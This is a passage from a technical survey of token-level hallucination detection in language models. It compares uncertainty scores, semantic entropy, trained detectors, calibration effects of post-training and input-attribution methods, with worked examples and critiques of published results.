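where $h_i$ combines the token's own surprisal and entropy, adjusted for how common the candidate words are. The weight $a_{ij}$ is the share of attention that token $i$ gives to the earlier token $j$. (Attention is the mechanism by which a language model draws information from earlier tokens.) To simplify, let $h_i$ be plain surprisal, and suppose "ings" gives half its attention to "Ell" and the rest to words that score zero. Its score rises from 0.11 to 0.11 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 2.53, or about 1.24, and the detector now flags it.

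The table gives the results with Llama-3-8B. Precision and recall are measured at the threshold that gives the best F1. Yeh and colleagues chose that threshold using the test labels, so a real detector would probably do somewhat worse.

| | AUROC | PR-AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
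| SAR | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Focus is clearly the best score, but about three in five of its warnings are false. Surprisal has the lowest PR-AUC, barely above the 0.15 expected from guessing. CCP has the lowest F1, and its precision and recall match those of a detector that flags every entity.

Some of Focus's advantage probably comes from its keyword filter rather than from better uncertainty estimates. In these biographies, 31% of proper nouns and 36% of numbers are hallucinated, compared with 12% of prepositions and similar words, so ignoring minor words would help by itself. Among names, Focus misses few errors but raises many false alarms. In a biography of the actress Taral Hicks, it flagged "American" and the film title *A Bronx Tale*, both correct.

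SAR has the opposite problem, with the fewest false alarms for most types of word and the most misses. In one biography it gave "Santa Cruz" a low score, because deleting either "Santa" or "Cruz" hardly changes the meaning of the sentence.

Plain surprisal tends to be higher at the start of a sentence, where many continuations are possible, and to fall as the sentence goes on. Hallucinations follow the opposite pattern, making up 9% of the first six words, 25% of the middle and 36% of the last six. In a biography of the footballer Fernandinho, surprisal was higher for the harmless opening "Fernandinho began" than for the false "Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005" near the end. Focus caught that error by linking it to the earlier "Ukrainian club", which was also wrong. But because Focus passes uncertainty from earlier words to later ones, it also flags correct words late in a sentence more often.

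Yeh and colleagues repeated the test with 17 open models, including Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. Focus was the best score in every model family, and the choice of score mattered more than the choice of model. Larger models were usually no better than smaller ones from the same family, with AUROC differences typically below 0.01. The exception was Focus with Gemma 2, where the two sizes differed by 0.12.

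ChatGPT wrote the biographies and these 17 models only scored them, so the scores measure how predictable the text was to those models. Llama-3-8B could assign a low probability to an obscure fact that ChatGPT had learned well, or a high probability to a name that ChatGPT had guessed. ChatGPT's own probabilities might have been better or worse at identifying the hallucinated words.

### Variation across samples

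Another approach is to have the model answer several times and look for tokens whose probability changes. Kumar (2025), in *Detecting Token-Level Hallucinations Using Variance Signals*, samples three answers to each prompt. At each position $t$, the score is the variance of the log-probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote there:

$$\mathrm{Var}_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ln p_t^{(i)} - \mu_t\right)^2$$

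Here $n$ is the number of answers, $p_t^{(i)}$ is the probability of the token at position $t$ in answer $i$, and $\mu_t$ is the mean of the log-probabilities. The detector flags a position if the variance exceeds 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give a variance of 0.86, so the detector flags that position. Three probabilities of 0.1 give a variance of zero, so the detector does not flag the position, even though the model's uncertainty was high each time.

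The method also compares tokens at the same position in different answers, and these may be unrelated. If one answer begins "Marie Curie discovered" and another begins "It was Marie Curie", the third token is "discovered" in the first and "Marie" in the second (counting each word as one token). A difference in their probabilities is weak evidence of whether either answer is true.

Kumar tested three models on 100 questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer. The detector flagged 72% of tokens from GPT-Neo-125M, 65% from Falcon-1B and 27% from Mistral-7B. Kumar calls these hallucination rates and concludes that larger models hallucinate less. But Kumar didn't compare the flags with labels, so there is no precision, recall or AUROC to show whether the flagged tokens were wrong. A model that confidently repeats the same false answer would get a low hallucination rate.

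The calculations also seem to have a problem. With a single sample the variance is always zero, so the detector should flag nothing, yet Kumar reports a rate of about 60% for Mistral-7B in that case.

### Uncertainty in the Mu-SHROOM contest

The Mu-SHROOM competition, which 43 teams entered, tested this kind of method against human labels. *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vemula and Krishnamurthy, 2025) describes a system that used only uncertainty and needed neither reference texts nor training. The system ranked 18th on average.

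Their system samples 20 new answers to the question and cuts the original answer into short, overlapping windows. For each window, it searches the new answers for similar passages. A window gets a high score if few new answers contain a match, or if the matches vary in wording and meaning. All the new answers came from one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, although 38 models had written the texts in the competition. The temperature was only 0.1, so the 20 answers probably didn't differ much, which would weaken a signal based on variation.

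The system's marked spans had an average IoU of 0.37 with the human-marked spans over the 14 languages. A baseline that marks every character of every answer as hallucinated scored only slightly lower, at 0.34, and it beat the system in Finnish, Swedish (0.54 to 0.40) and Chinese. The system's scores did contain some information about which words were wrong. Their correlations with the soft labels, which reflect where people saw errors, ranged from 0.16 to 0.39, while the baseline's were close to zero.

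Entries that used retrieval did much better. The system in *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) came first on average. It searches the web for relevant text, prompts a language model to pick out whatever that text doesn't support, and finds those words in the answer. With GPT-4o and an automatically improved prompt, its IoU averaged about 0.61.

Retrieval wasn't the only reason for the gap. In English, a simpler version with GPT-4o-mini scored 0.56 with retrieved text and 0.44 without it, while Vemula and Krishnamurthy's system scored 0.37. A capable model can evidently recognise some errors from its own knowledge. Huang and colleagues also labelled the English validation questions themselves, and their average IoU with the official labels was only 0.43, so an IoU well below 1 is normal on this task, even for people.

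Several teams combined approaches:

- Hong, Markchom and colleagues (2025), in *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, modified two existing detectors, one of which was SelfCheckGPT. They gave it external knowledge so that it no longer depended only on agreement between sampled answers. Their average IoU was 0.53.
- Rykov, Olisov and colleagues (2025), in *SmurfCat at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, combined uncertainty scores with a language model that they had fine-tuned, meaning trained further, to mark hallucinations. They came third in four languages and in the top ten in the rest.
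- Anschütz, Gikalo and colleagues (2025), in *TUM-MiKaNi at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, combined Wikipedia retrieval with a fine-tuned classifier and reached the top ten in eight languages.
- Chandler, Abburi and colleagues (2025), in *Deloitte (Drocks) at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, generated extra context and trained a token classifier on a language model's internal features. Chandler and colleagues came first in French and in the top ten in 12 other languages.

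These rankings don't show how much each component contributed. But Tufa and colleagues compared two approaches within one team and found that prompting a model with external knowledge worked better than fine-tuning.

### Detectors trained on labelled tokens

A trained detector can learn from examples to mark a whole name as wrong, including the tokens that were easy to predict, so it doesn't depend on errors looking uncertain. Rykov and colleagues compared trained detectors with uncertainty scores on PsiloQA. The table shows their English results, with average precision and IoU calculated over characters.

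| | Reads the Wikipedia passage? | Average precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | No | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| CCP | No | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Focus | No | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| LettuceDetect, trained on RAGTruth | Yes | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| mmBERT, trained on PsiloQA | Yes | 0.85 | 0.71 |

mmBERT has only 307 million parameters, and it beat all three uncertainty scores on both measures in all 14 languages. It had the advantage of reading the passage, but so did LettuceDetect, which did worse than the uncertainty scores in English. Training on the right kind of data therefore seems to matter at least as much as having the reference. mmBERT learned from answers by the same generators as those in the test, with labels from the same model, GPT-4o.

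The three uncertainty scores have the same IoU, to two decimal places of a percentage point, in each of English, Finnish, Hindi and Czech. Three different formulas are unlikely to mark exactly the same words. One simple explanation is that the best threshold on the validation data may have been so low that each detector marked the entire answer. If so, these IoU figures are just the score for marking everything, as the Mu-SHROOM baseline does.

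A more recent trained detector is TokenHD, the token-scoring system that Min and colleagues published in 2026. It reads a problem and a model's answer in one pass, without a reference solution. The training works as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini writes two answers to each of a large set of mathematical problems.
2. Four other models mark the errors in each answer. A weighted average of their marks gives each token a score between 0 and 1, with more weight on the models whose marks have proved more reliable.
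3. A small model, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, learns to predict these scores. Hallucinated tokens are rare, so mistakes on them count for more. If 5% of tokens are hallucinated, each one gets 19 times the weight of a correct token.

On answers with errors from the Math-500 benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter version had a token-level F1 of 65%, compared with 49% for the same model before this training. The smallest version improved from 10% to 64%, above the 55% of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about fifty times its size. On answers without errors, the largest version left 98.7% of tokens unflagged. OpenAI models labelled the test answers, and two of the four models that marked the training data were also from OpenAI, so the detector may have learned some patterns these models share in marking where an error begins and ends.

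The detector is less accurate on unfamiliar material. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter version's F1 on faulty answers before and after Min and colleagues added programming problems and answers by Gemini 2.0 Flash to the training data.

| | Original training | With added data |
|---|---|---|
| Maths by GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 65% |
| Code by GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 74% |
| Maths by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 42% |
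| Code by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 68% |

More training data largely solved the problem for code but made almost no difference for Gemini's mathematical answers, even though the new data included such answers. Perhaps a stronger model's remaining mistakes are harder to spot.

Trained detectors seem to have a similar problem with factual text. *Enoki* (2026) tested several of them on the HalluEntity biographies. Five detectors fine-tuned on RAGTruth or PsiloQA had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.72 and a PR-AUC of 0.30 to 0.39. GPT-5.2, prompted without special training, reached 0.78 and 0.37. Yeh and colleagues measured 0.78 and 0.40 for Focus, so on these biographies it was about as good as GPT-5.2 and better than the fine-tuned detectors, although the two papers may have processed the data differently. The best system in *Enoki* extracts individual facts and verifies each one. Its AUROC of 0.80 was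 only slightly higher than that of Focus, but its PR-AUC was 0.55, which means far fewer false alarms for the same number of errors found.

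## Why do uncertainty scores miss confident errors?

An uncertainty score can reveal an error only if the model was uncertain when it made the error. But models assign high probability to some false answers, and the score misses those errors. It can also flag correct text when the model is uncertain only because many wordings or answers would be acceptable.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

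Uncertainty is aleatoric when several outputs are acceptable and epistemic when the model lacks knowledge. A model asked to name a French river might split its probability among the Seine, the Loire and the Rhône. Its entropy is high, but all three answers are correct. If asked when an obscure bridge opened, the model might split its probability in the same proportions among three years, at least two of which are wrong. Token entropy is the same in both cases, but a detector should flag only the second.

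The distinction isn't always clear. If a user asks "When did it open?" without naming the bridge, the problem is in the question rather than in the model's knowledge. Hajji and colleagues adopt a third category for such cases, underspecification uncertainty, which also covers source texts that omit information needed for the answer.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, removes the uncertainty that comes only from wording. Suppose a model is asked when a bridge opened, and the correct answer is 1932.

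1. Sample several answers. Here the model writes "1932", "In 1932", "It opened in 1932", "The bridge opened in 1932" and "1934".
2. Group the answers by meaning. Four of them mean 1932 and one means 1934. A second model usually does the grouping. For example, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, prompt a language model to reduce each answer to a short standard form.
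3. Compute the entropy of the groups, which is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or 0.50.

If the detector treated the five answers as separate strings, the entropy would be ln 5, or 1.61, the same as if the model had named five different years. Grouping the answers by meaning prevents false alarms caused by differences in wording. It doesn't help with the French rivers, because five different rivers count as five meanings even if all of them are correct.

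Published formulas vary. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) averages −ln *p* over the groups, where *p* is a group's probability. This weights large and small groups equally and would give 0.92 in the example.

Semantic entropy can't catch an error that appears in every sample. If all five answers wrongly give 1934, they form one group and the entropy is zero, as it would be for five correct answers. A model that gives 1934 a probability of 97% will produce five such answers 86% of the time. Drawing more samples hardly helps, because the true entropy is only about 0.13 if the other 3% goes to 1932.

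*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* studies how spurious correlations in the training data can cause confident errors. For example, if most people with a certain surname in the training data are Italian, a model may confidently call a French person with that name Italian. In controlled experiments and in tests of existing models, including GPT-5, these errors persisted in larger models, and filtering answers by confidence did not remove them.

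### Certain and wrong despite knowing the answer

A model might be confidently wrong because it learned a falsehood. Simhi and colleagues looked for a stranger case, in which the model can give the right answer but confidently gives a wrong one. They tested versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma with 7 to 27 billion parameters on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. The procedure was as follows:

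1. Ask each question six times, once taking the most probable answer and five times sampling at a temperature of 0.5. Keep the question only if all six answers are correct.
2. Ask it again after a different introduction. One is a request for help with a school project. Another describes a student called Bob who only needs to pass a test, and contains deliberate spelling mistakes.
3. Collect the answers that are now wrong and measure how certain the model was.

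The study measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, it used the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers in a sample with equal numbers of both. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still classed as certain. A stricter threshold would catch more of them but also flag more correct answers.

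In *HACK*, the same group (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with more ordinary prompts, which human annotators had rated as neutral, and found that 9% to 43% of errors were made with high certainty. The share depends on how certainty is measured. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, it was 40% by first-token probability and 20% by semantic entropy, so sampling several answers helped but left many errors undetected.

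These figures are shares of the errors, not of all answers. Among questions it had shown it could answer, Mistral-7B got about 5% wrong on TriviaQA and 9% on Natural Questions. Multiplying these rates by the share of errors made with high certainty gives roughly 1% and 4% of those questions. Such errors are therefore uncommon, but they account for a large part of what a detector misses.

"Knowing the answer" is also a fairly loose standard here. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 70% and one wrong answer 30% will choose the right one about 84% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and will pass all five sampled trials 43% of the time. Some of the "known" answers may have been only preferences that a different prompt could reverse.

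Simhi and colleagues argue that high-certainty errors are a distinct group rather than noise, because the same ones recur under different prompts. With Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the high-certainty errors under two prompts had an overlap (intersection over union) of 27%, compared with 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. The errors are evidently repeatable, but the comparison doesn't establish that they have a different cause from other errors. If certainty depends largely on the question, errors selected for high certainty would overlap more than random ones anyway.

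### Misleading context

A false statement in the prompt can also produce a confident error. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) used 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, along with the passages that support the answers. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote the passages to include plausible but false content. Fanar1-9B, Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B answered each question 15 times without a passage, 15 times with the correct passage and 15 times with the false one.

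The share of correct answers per question was mostly close to 100% with the correct passage, mostly close to zero with the false passage, and spread between these extremes without a passage.

To measure confidence, Zhou and colleagues used a method that treats a token's raw logits as amounts of evidence. If $a_1, \dots, a_K$ are the $K$ highest logits and $a_0$ is their sum, the two kinds of uncertainty are

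$$\mathrm{AU} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{a_k}{a_0}\left(\psi(a_k+1)-\psi(a_0+1)\right) \qquad \mathrm{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k+1)}$$

The digamma function $\psi$ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, so the aleatoric score (AU) is roughly the entropy of the logits after each is divided by their sum. The epistemic score (EU) falls as the logits rise.

In one example, Qwen2.5-7B was asked who the president of the United States is. Without context, it answered "Joe Biden", which was correct when the model was trained, and its highest logit was 30.6. After reading that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it gave that name, and its highest logit was 45.3. The epistemic score, computed from the four highest logits, fell from 0.038 to 0.029, and the ordinary probability of the first token rose from about 98% to nearly 100%.

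In the main results, epistemic uncertainty fell when a correct passage turned mostly wrong answers into mostly right ones, as it should. When a false passage turned mostly right answers into mostly wrong ones, the scores became more concentrated at low values in all three models, most strongly in Gemma3-12B. Ideally, uncertainty would have risen, because the false passage conflicts with the model's earlier answers. Zhou and colleagues plot the distributions without giving averages, so the size of the shift is hard to state.

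They also scored each answer by its most confident tokens, which are likely to include words the model copied from the passage, so the result doesn't rule out a warning sign elsewhere in the answer. It does fit with how language models work, since a passage that states an answer makes that answer a very likely continuation. "Oliver Trump" is factually wrong but faithful to the source, so it would be acceptable in a summary of the passage.

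The division into aleatoric and epistemic scores also calls for some caution. Adding 10 to logits of 2, 1 and 0 leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the epistemic score from 0.50 to 0.08. Whether that difference reflects the model's knowledge has to be tested, and the evidence is not encouraging. Zhou and colleagues tested a detector that combines the two scores on three models and three sets of questions without passages. It beat the mean log-probability in only three of the nine combinations, and its average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.68 for the mean log-probability.

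### Which errors sampling and attention catch

Hajji and colleagues compared detectors on six open models with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters, separating errors of knowledge from errors in using a source. The knowledge tests used factual questions without a source, including some about things that don't exist. Semantic entropy, calculated from ten sampled answers, was the best detector on these tests. A model that has to make up an answer tends to give a different one each time.

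The source tests used passages that lacked the answer, contradicted real-world facts or contradicted themselves. Semantic entropy did poorly on these, apparently because the models gave nearly the same wrong answer in every sample. Attention-based detectors did better. The table shows results for Qwen-2.5-7B on the self-contradictory passages.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.47 |
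| Perplexity | 0.50 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.51 |
| RAUQ, attention to the previous token | 0.71 |
| RAUQ, attention to the input | 0.72 |

RAUQ, an existing method that Hajji and colleagues adapted, combines each token's probability $p_t$ with the confidence $c_{t-1}$ carried over from the token before:

$$c_t = \alpha p_t + (1-\alpha)\,a_t\,c_{t-1}$$

The term $a_t$ is the token's attention to its predecessor in the original version and its average attention to the input tokens in the adapted version. The idea is that a model that attends little to the source is probably relying on memory. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms, and the uncertainty score is the mean of $-\ln c_t$ over the answer.

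This idea may not explain the results. The original version, which doesn't measure attention to the source separately, did almost as well. Also, a token's attention adds up to one, so its average over an input of 300 tokens can't exceed 1/300. That makes the second term negligible, so the score should rank answers much as perplexity does, yet perplexity did no better than guessing. Something else, such as answer length, may be contributing. Length would affect the score if the calculation starts from the full probability of the first token instead of multiplying it by $\alpha$. Hajji and colleagues also chose $\alpha$ to maximise AUROC on the same benchmarks, which favours their method.

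Semantic entropy's weakness on these tests is better supported, and it matters for systems that answer from retrieved documents. If a document is misleading or leaves out the answer, agreement between samples is poor evidence that the model's answer is right.

### Cheap indicators of risk

One could defend uncertainty scores as a way to estimate the risk of error with little compute, rather than to determine whether an answer is true. A score that misses some errors can still help in deciding which answers to check first.

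Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, tested this kind of use on TriviaQA. Their system retrieved supporting text only when the model's confidence was low. For open questions, they measured confidence by asking the model whether its answer was correct and reading the probability of "Yes", which takes one extra token. The system retrieved text for 58% of the questions and obtained 95% of the accuracy gain from retrieving for all of them. Choosing 58% of the questions at random would, on average, obtain about 58% of the gain.

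This is a good argument for using the scores to raise average accuracy with limited resources. It is weaker where a single missed error does serious harm, because the confident errors are among the 42% of answers that the system doesn't check.

### Calibration after post-training

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers with a probability of 70% are correct 70% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

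$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$. If every answer has 90% confidence but only 60% are correct, the ECE is 0.30.

A base model has learned only to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant through instruction tuning on example conversations and, usually, through reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred outputs. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. Post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but also raised the ECE from 0.06 to 0.19. Putting the question in the chat format that assistants normally use raised the ECE further, to 0.22. In that format,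 the ECE varied widely between models. It was 0.11 for the largest Llama 3.1 model tested and 0.42 for the smallest Gemma 3.

*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that calibration worsened in every language tested, including languages unlikely to appear in the tuning data.

Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation for why base models are calibrated. Suppose a model is 70% confident in its answers but only 60% of them are correct. Lowering the probability of those answers would improve its predictions of the training text, so training should already have made that change if it was easy to learn. Making the change requires the model to implicitly estimate how likely each answer is before it starts writing. Their experiments, on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, fit this account. Base models were well calibrated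 over meanings when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not reliably so when they reasoned step by step first, because the answer then depends on reasoning that the model hasn't yet written. Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated in any format.

Xie and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning keeps adding probability to outputs with even slightly higher rewards, until the model is almost certain of them. Evaluation may also encourage overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

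Poor calibration doesn't necessarily make a detector worse at ranking answers. If post-training raised every probability but kept their order, AUROC would stay the same, and only the threshold would need to change. The experiments in *HACK* suggest that this is part of what happens. About 20% of the wrong answers from the base version of Mistral-7B had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of those from the instruction-tuned version had one of at least 0.9. The table shows the share of errors that counted as certain after Simhi and colleagues chose thresholds separately.

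| | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| First-token probability, TriviaQA | 18% | 22% |
| First-token probability, Natural Questions | 40% | 29% |
| Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | 11% | 23% |
| Semantic entropy, Natural Questions | 20% | 31% |

With a new threshold, first-token probability missed slightly more errors on one dataset and fewer on the other. Semantic entropy missed more errors on both, perhaps because the tuned model's samples are less varied. The result comes from only one model, but it suggests that post-training may harm sampling methods more than it harms a single probability.

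Further training can reverse some of the damage. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on correct answers, many written by the model itself. The average ECE over seven tasks fell from 0.163 to 0.034, and AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.88. On the same data, GRPO, which uses rewards, and DPO, which uses preferences, made confidence less reliable. The training examples came from the same seven tasks as the test, so the improvement might not carry over to other kinds of question.

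## How does input attribution work, and what does it measure?

Input attribution estimates how much each input token contributed to a word of the output. The input includes both the prompt and the model's own earlier tokens. Attribution might catch some of the confident errors that uncertainty scores miss. For example, if a model invents a number while summarising a report, that number may have depended very little on the report.

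### Embeddings and gradients

A model first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training and usually thousands of numbers long. It then uses arithmetic to turn the embeddings into a logit for each candidate token, so a researcher can calculate the gradient of a logit with respect to each number in each embedding. If the gradient is 0.5, raising the number by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.005. Backpropagation calculates that logit's gradients for every input token in one backward pass.

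The simplest attribution score is the gradient norm, which is the overall size of a token's gradient. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this norm measures the largest effect that a small change of fixed size to the embedding could have. It is therefore a measure of sensitivity. Because it has no sign, it can't distinguish a token that raised the logit from one that lowered it.

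Input-times-gradient takes the embedding itself into account. For token $i$, with embedding $x_i$ and an output score $F$, it is

$$A_i = \sum_d x_{i,d}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{i,d}}$$

where $d$ runs over the numbers in the embedding. Take two tokens with embeddings of only two numbers each:

| | Embedding | Gradient | Calculation | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | (2, −1) | (0.5, 0.2) | 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 | 0.8 |
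| Second token | (1, 1) | (0.1, −0.3) | 1 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.3 | −0.2 |

The first token raised the score and the second lowered it. More exactly, 0.8 estimates how far the score would fall if the first embedding were reduced to zeros, assuming the gradient stayed the same throughout. Attribution can differ from sensitivity. With the same gradient, an embedding of (2, −5) would have an attribution of 0, even though the score would be just as sensitive to it.

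### Which output score?

$F$ can be the written token's logit, log-probability or probability. An input token that raises every logit by the same amount contributes to the written token's logit but not to its probability. Attributions to a probability or log-probability also shrink as the model becomes more certain. The gradient of a probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. The raw size of such attributions would therefore partly duplicate an uncertainty score.

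*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) compared the three choices on 120 factual questions with OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model. The resulting rankings of the prompt tokens correlated with one another at only 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 would mean the same order. Two studies that both report "attribution" may therefore be measuring different things.

Input attribution can also measure what affects the model's uncertainty, rather than its score for a particular token. Temperature Scope, one of the methods Liu and colleagues propose, estimates which input tokens control how concentrated the model's probabilities are.

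### Saturation and integrated gradients

A gradient describes only what happens very close to the actual input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with the function

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1-x)$$

The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x=2$ the output is 1, and it would be 0 if $x$ were 0, so the input affects the output. But the gradient at $x=2$ is zero, a problem known as saturation, so input-times-gradient gives 2 × 0 = 0.

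Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, which represents missing information, to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $i$ indexes a single number in an embedding, and a token's attribution is the sum of the attributions of its numbers. In the example, the baseline is 0. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so it averages 0.5. The attribution is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1.

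In practice, a program averages the gradients at a limited number of points. In this example, five evenly spaced points, ending at the input, give 0.8, and 25 give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the exact value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Integrated gradients therefore takes tens or hundreds of times as much computation as input-times-gradient. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (Tang, Fomicheva and Specia, 2022) uses a single point, the input itself, to keep the computation low enough for use during training. With a baseline of zeros, this is the same as input-times-gradient, so the saturation problem returns.

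Integrated gradients has a property called completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the total change in the output:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

This lets users describe a token's share of the output and check whether they have used enough points. The check can fail badly, as it did for OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer sends a token to a few of its many subnetworks. When the choice of subnetworks changes along the line, the output jumps, and gradients don't capture the jump. Nguyen found that the median discrepancy was 56% of the total change with 20 points, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Keeping the choice of subnetworks fixed reduced it to 17% with 200 points.

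### Choosing a baseline

Even a complete attribution depends on the baseline. For example, the function $F = x_1x_2$ outputs 6 when $x_1=2$ and $x_2=3$. Integrated gradients assigns 3 to each input if the baseline is (0, 0). If the baseline is (1, 0), where the output is also 0, it assigns 1.5 to the first input and 4.5 to the second. The total is still 6, but the second input now appears three times as important as the first.

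In image recognition, a black image is a natural baseline, but text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of zeros. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zeros represent the extreme case of an unimportant word, though they acknowledge that this baseline doesn't correspond to any valid text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey, calls the zero baseline "often pathological" because the start of the line from baseline to input can lie far from anything the model saw in training. Training data doesn't constrain the gradients there, yet they count as much as those near the real input.

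### Attention, relevance and erasure

Several other methods avoid gradients or modify them.

**Attention weights**, the shares of attention that a token gives to earlier ones, take almost no extra computation to obtain because the model calculates them anyway. But a model has many layers, each with several sets of weights, and after the first layer each position contains information mixed from others. Attention rollout is meant to trace this mixing by multiplying the weights of successive layers, but it doesn't account for what information each position passes on.

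The evidence on whether attention explains a model's predictions is mixed. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) compared attention with gradients and with the effect of removing words. According to a later summary of the debate, *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), the measures were often uncorrelated, and very different attention weights could often produce the same prediction. Critics replied that this doesn't make attention useless as an explanation. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) found that attention does predict importance, but too noisily to be reliable. Most of these experiments used small text classifiers with a single attention mechanism, so they don't settle the question for current language models.

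**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)** divides the output score among the values in the previous layer, in proportion to their contributions, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input. Under its conservation principle, the total stays the same at every step.

**Erasure**, or leave-one-out, removes one token at a time and measures how much the output changes. It is easy to interpret, but a 1,000-token document requires 1,000 extra model runs. It can also miss information that appears twice. If a document gives a date in two places, deleting either one may not change the output, so both get a score near zero.

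*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares LRP and erasure on a product of three inputs, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The table adds the two gradient methods.

| | Input of 2 | Input of 3 | Input of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Input-times-gradient | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| LRP, if the network computes (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
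| LRP, if the network computes 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Suppose a network multiplies its inputs and outputs 24. Erasure gives each input the full 24, because removing any one of them makes the product zero. Integrated gradients divides the 24 equally among the inputs. LRP scores depend on the order of multiplication, even though the order doesn't affect the output, so two networks that always give the same answers can have different attributions.

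### From an attribution map to a detector

The scores for all the input tokens form an attribution map. A detector needs to reduce this map to a few numbers, and two common ones are the share of attribution that falls on the source and the entropy of the map. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) used both in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, with a version of LRP whose scores are never negative.

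Suppose a source has three tokens, with attributions of 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05, and the model's own earlier tokens have a total of 0.50. The features are calculated as follows:

1. Divide the source's total by the overall total. The source share is 0.50/1.00, or 50%.
2. Divide each source token's attribution by the source's total. This gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.
3. Compute the entropy of those shares, which is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.80.

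If the three source tokens had equal shares, the entropy would be ln 3, or 1.10. Entropy is low when the attribution is concentrated on a few tokens and high when it is spread out. The formula is the same as for token entropy, but applied to input tokens instead of candidate outputs. Input-times-gradient can give negative scores, so researchers often take absolute values before calculating shares. The two tokens in the earlier example, with scores of 0.8 and −0.2, would then have shares of 80% and 20%.

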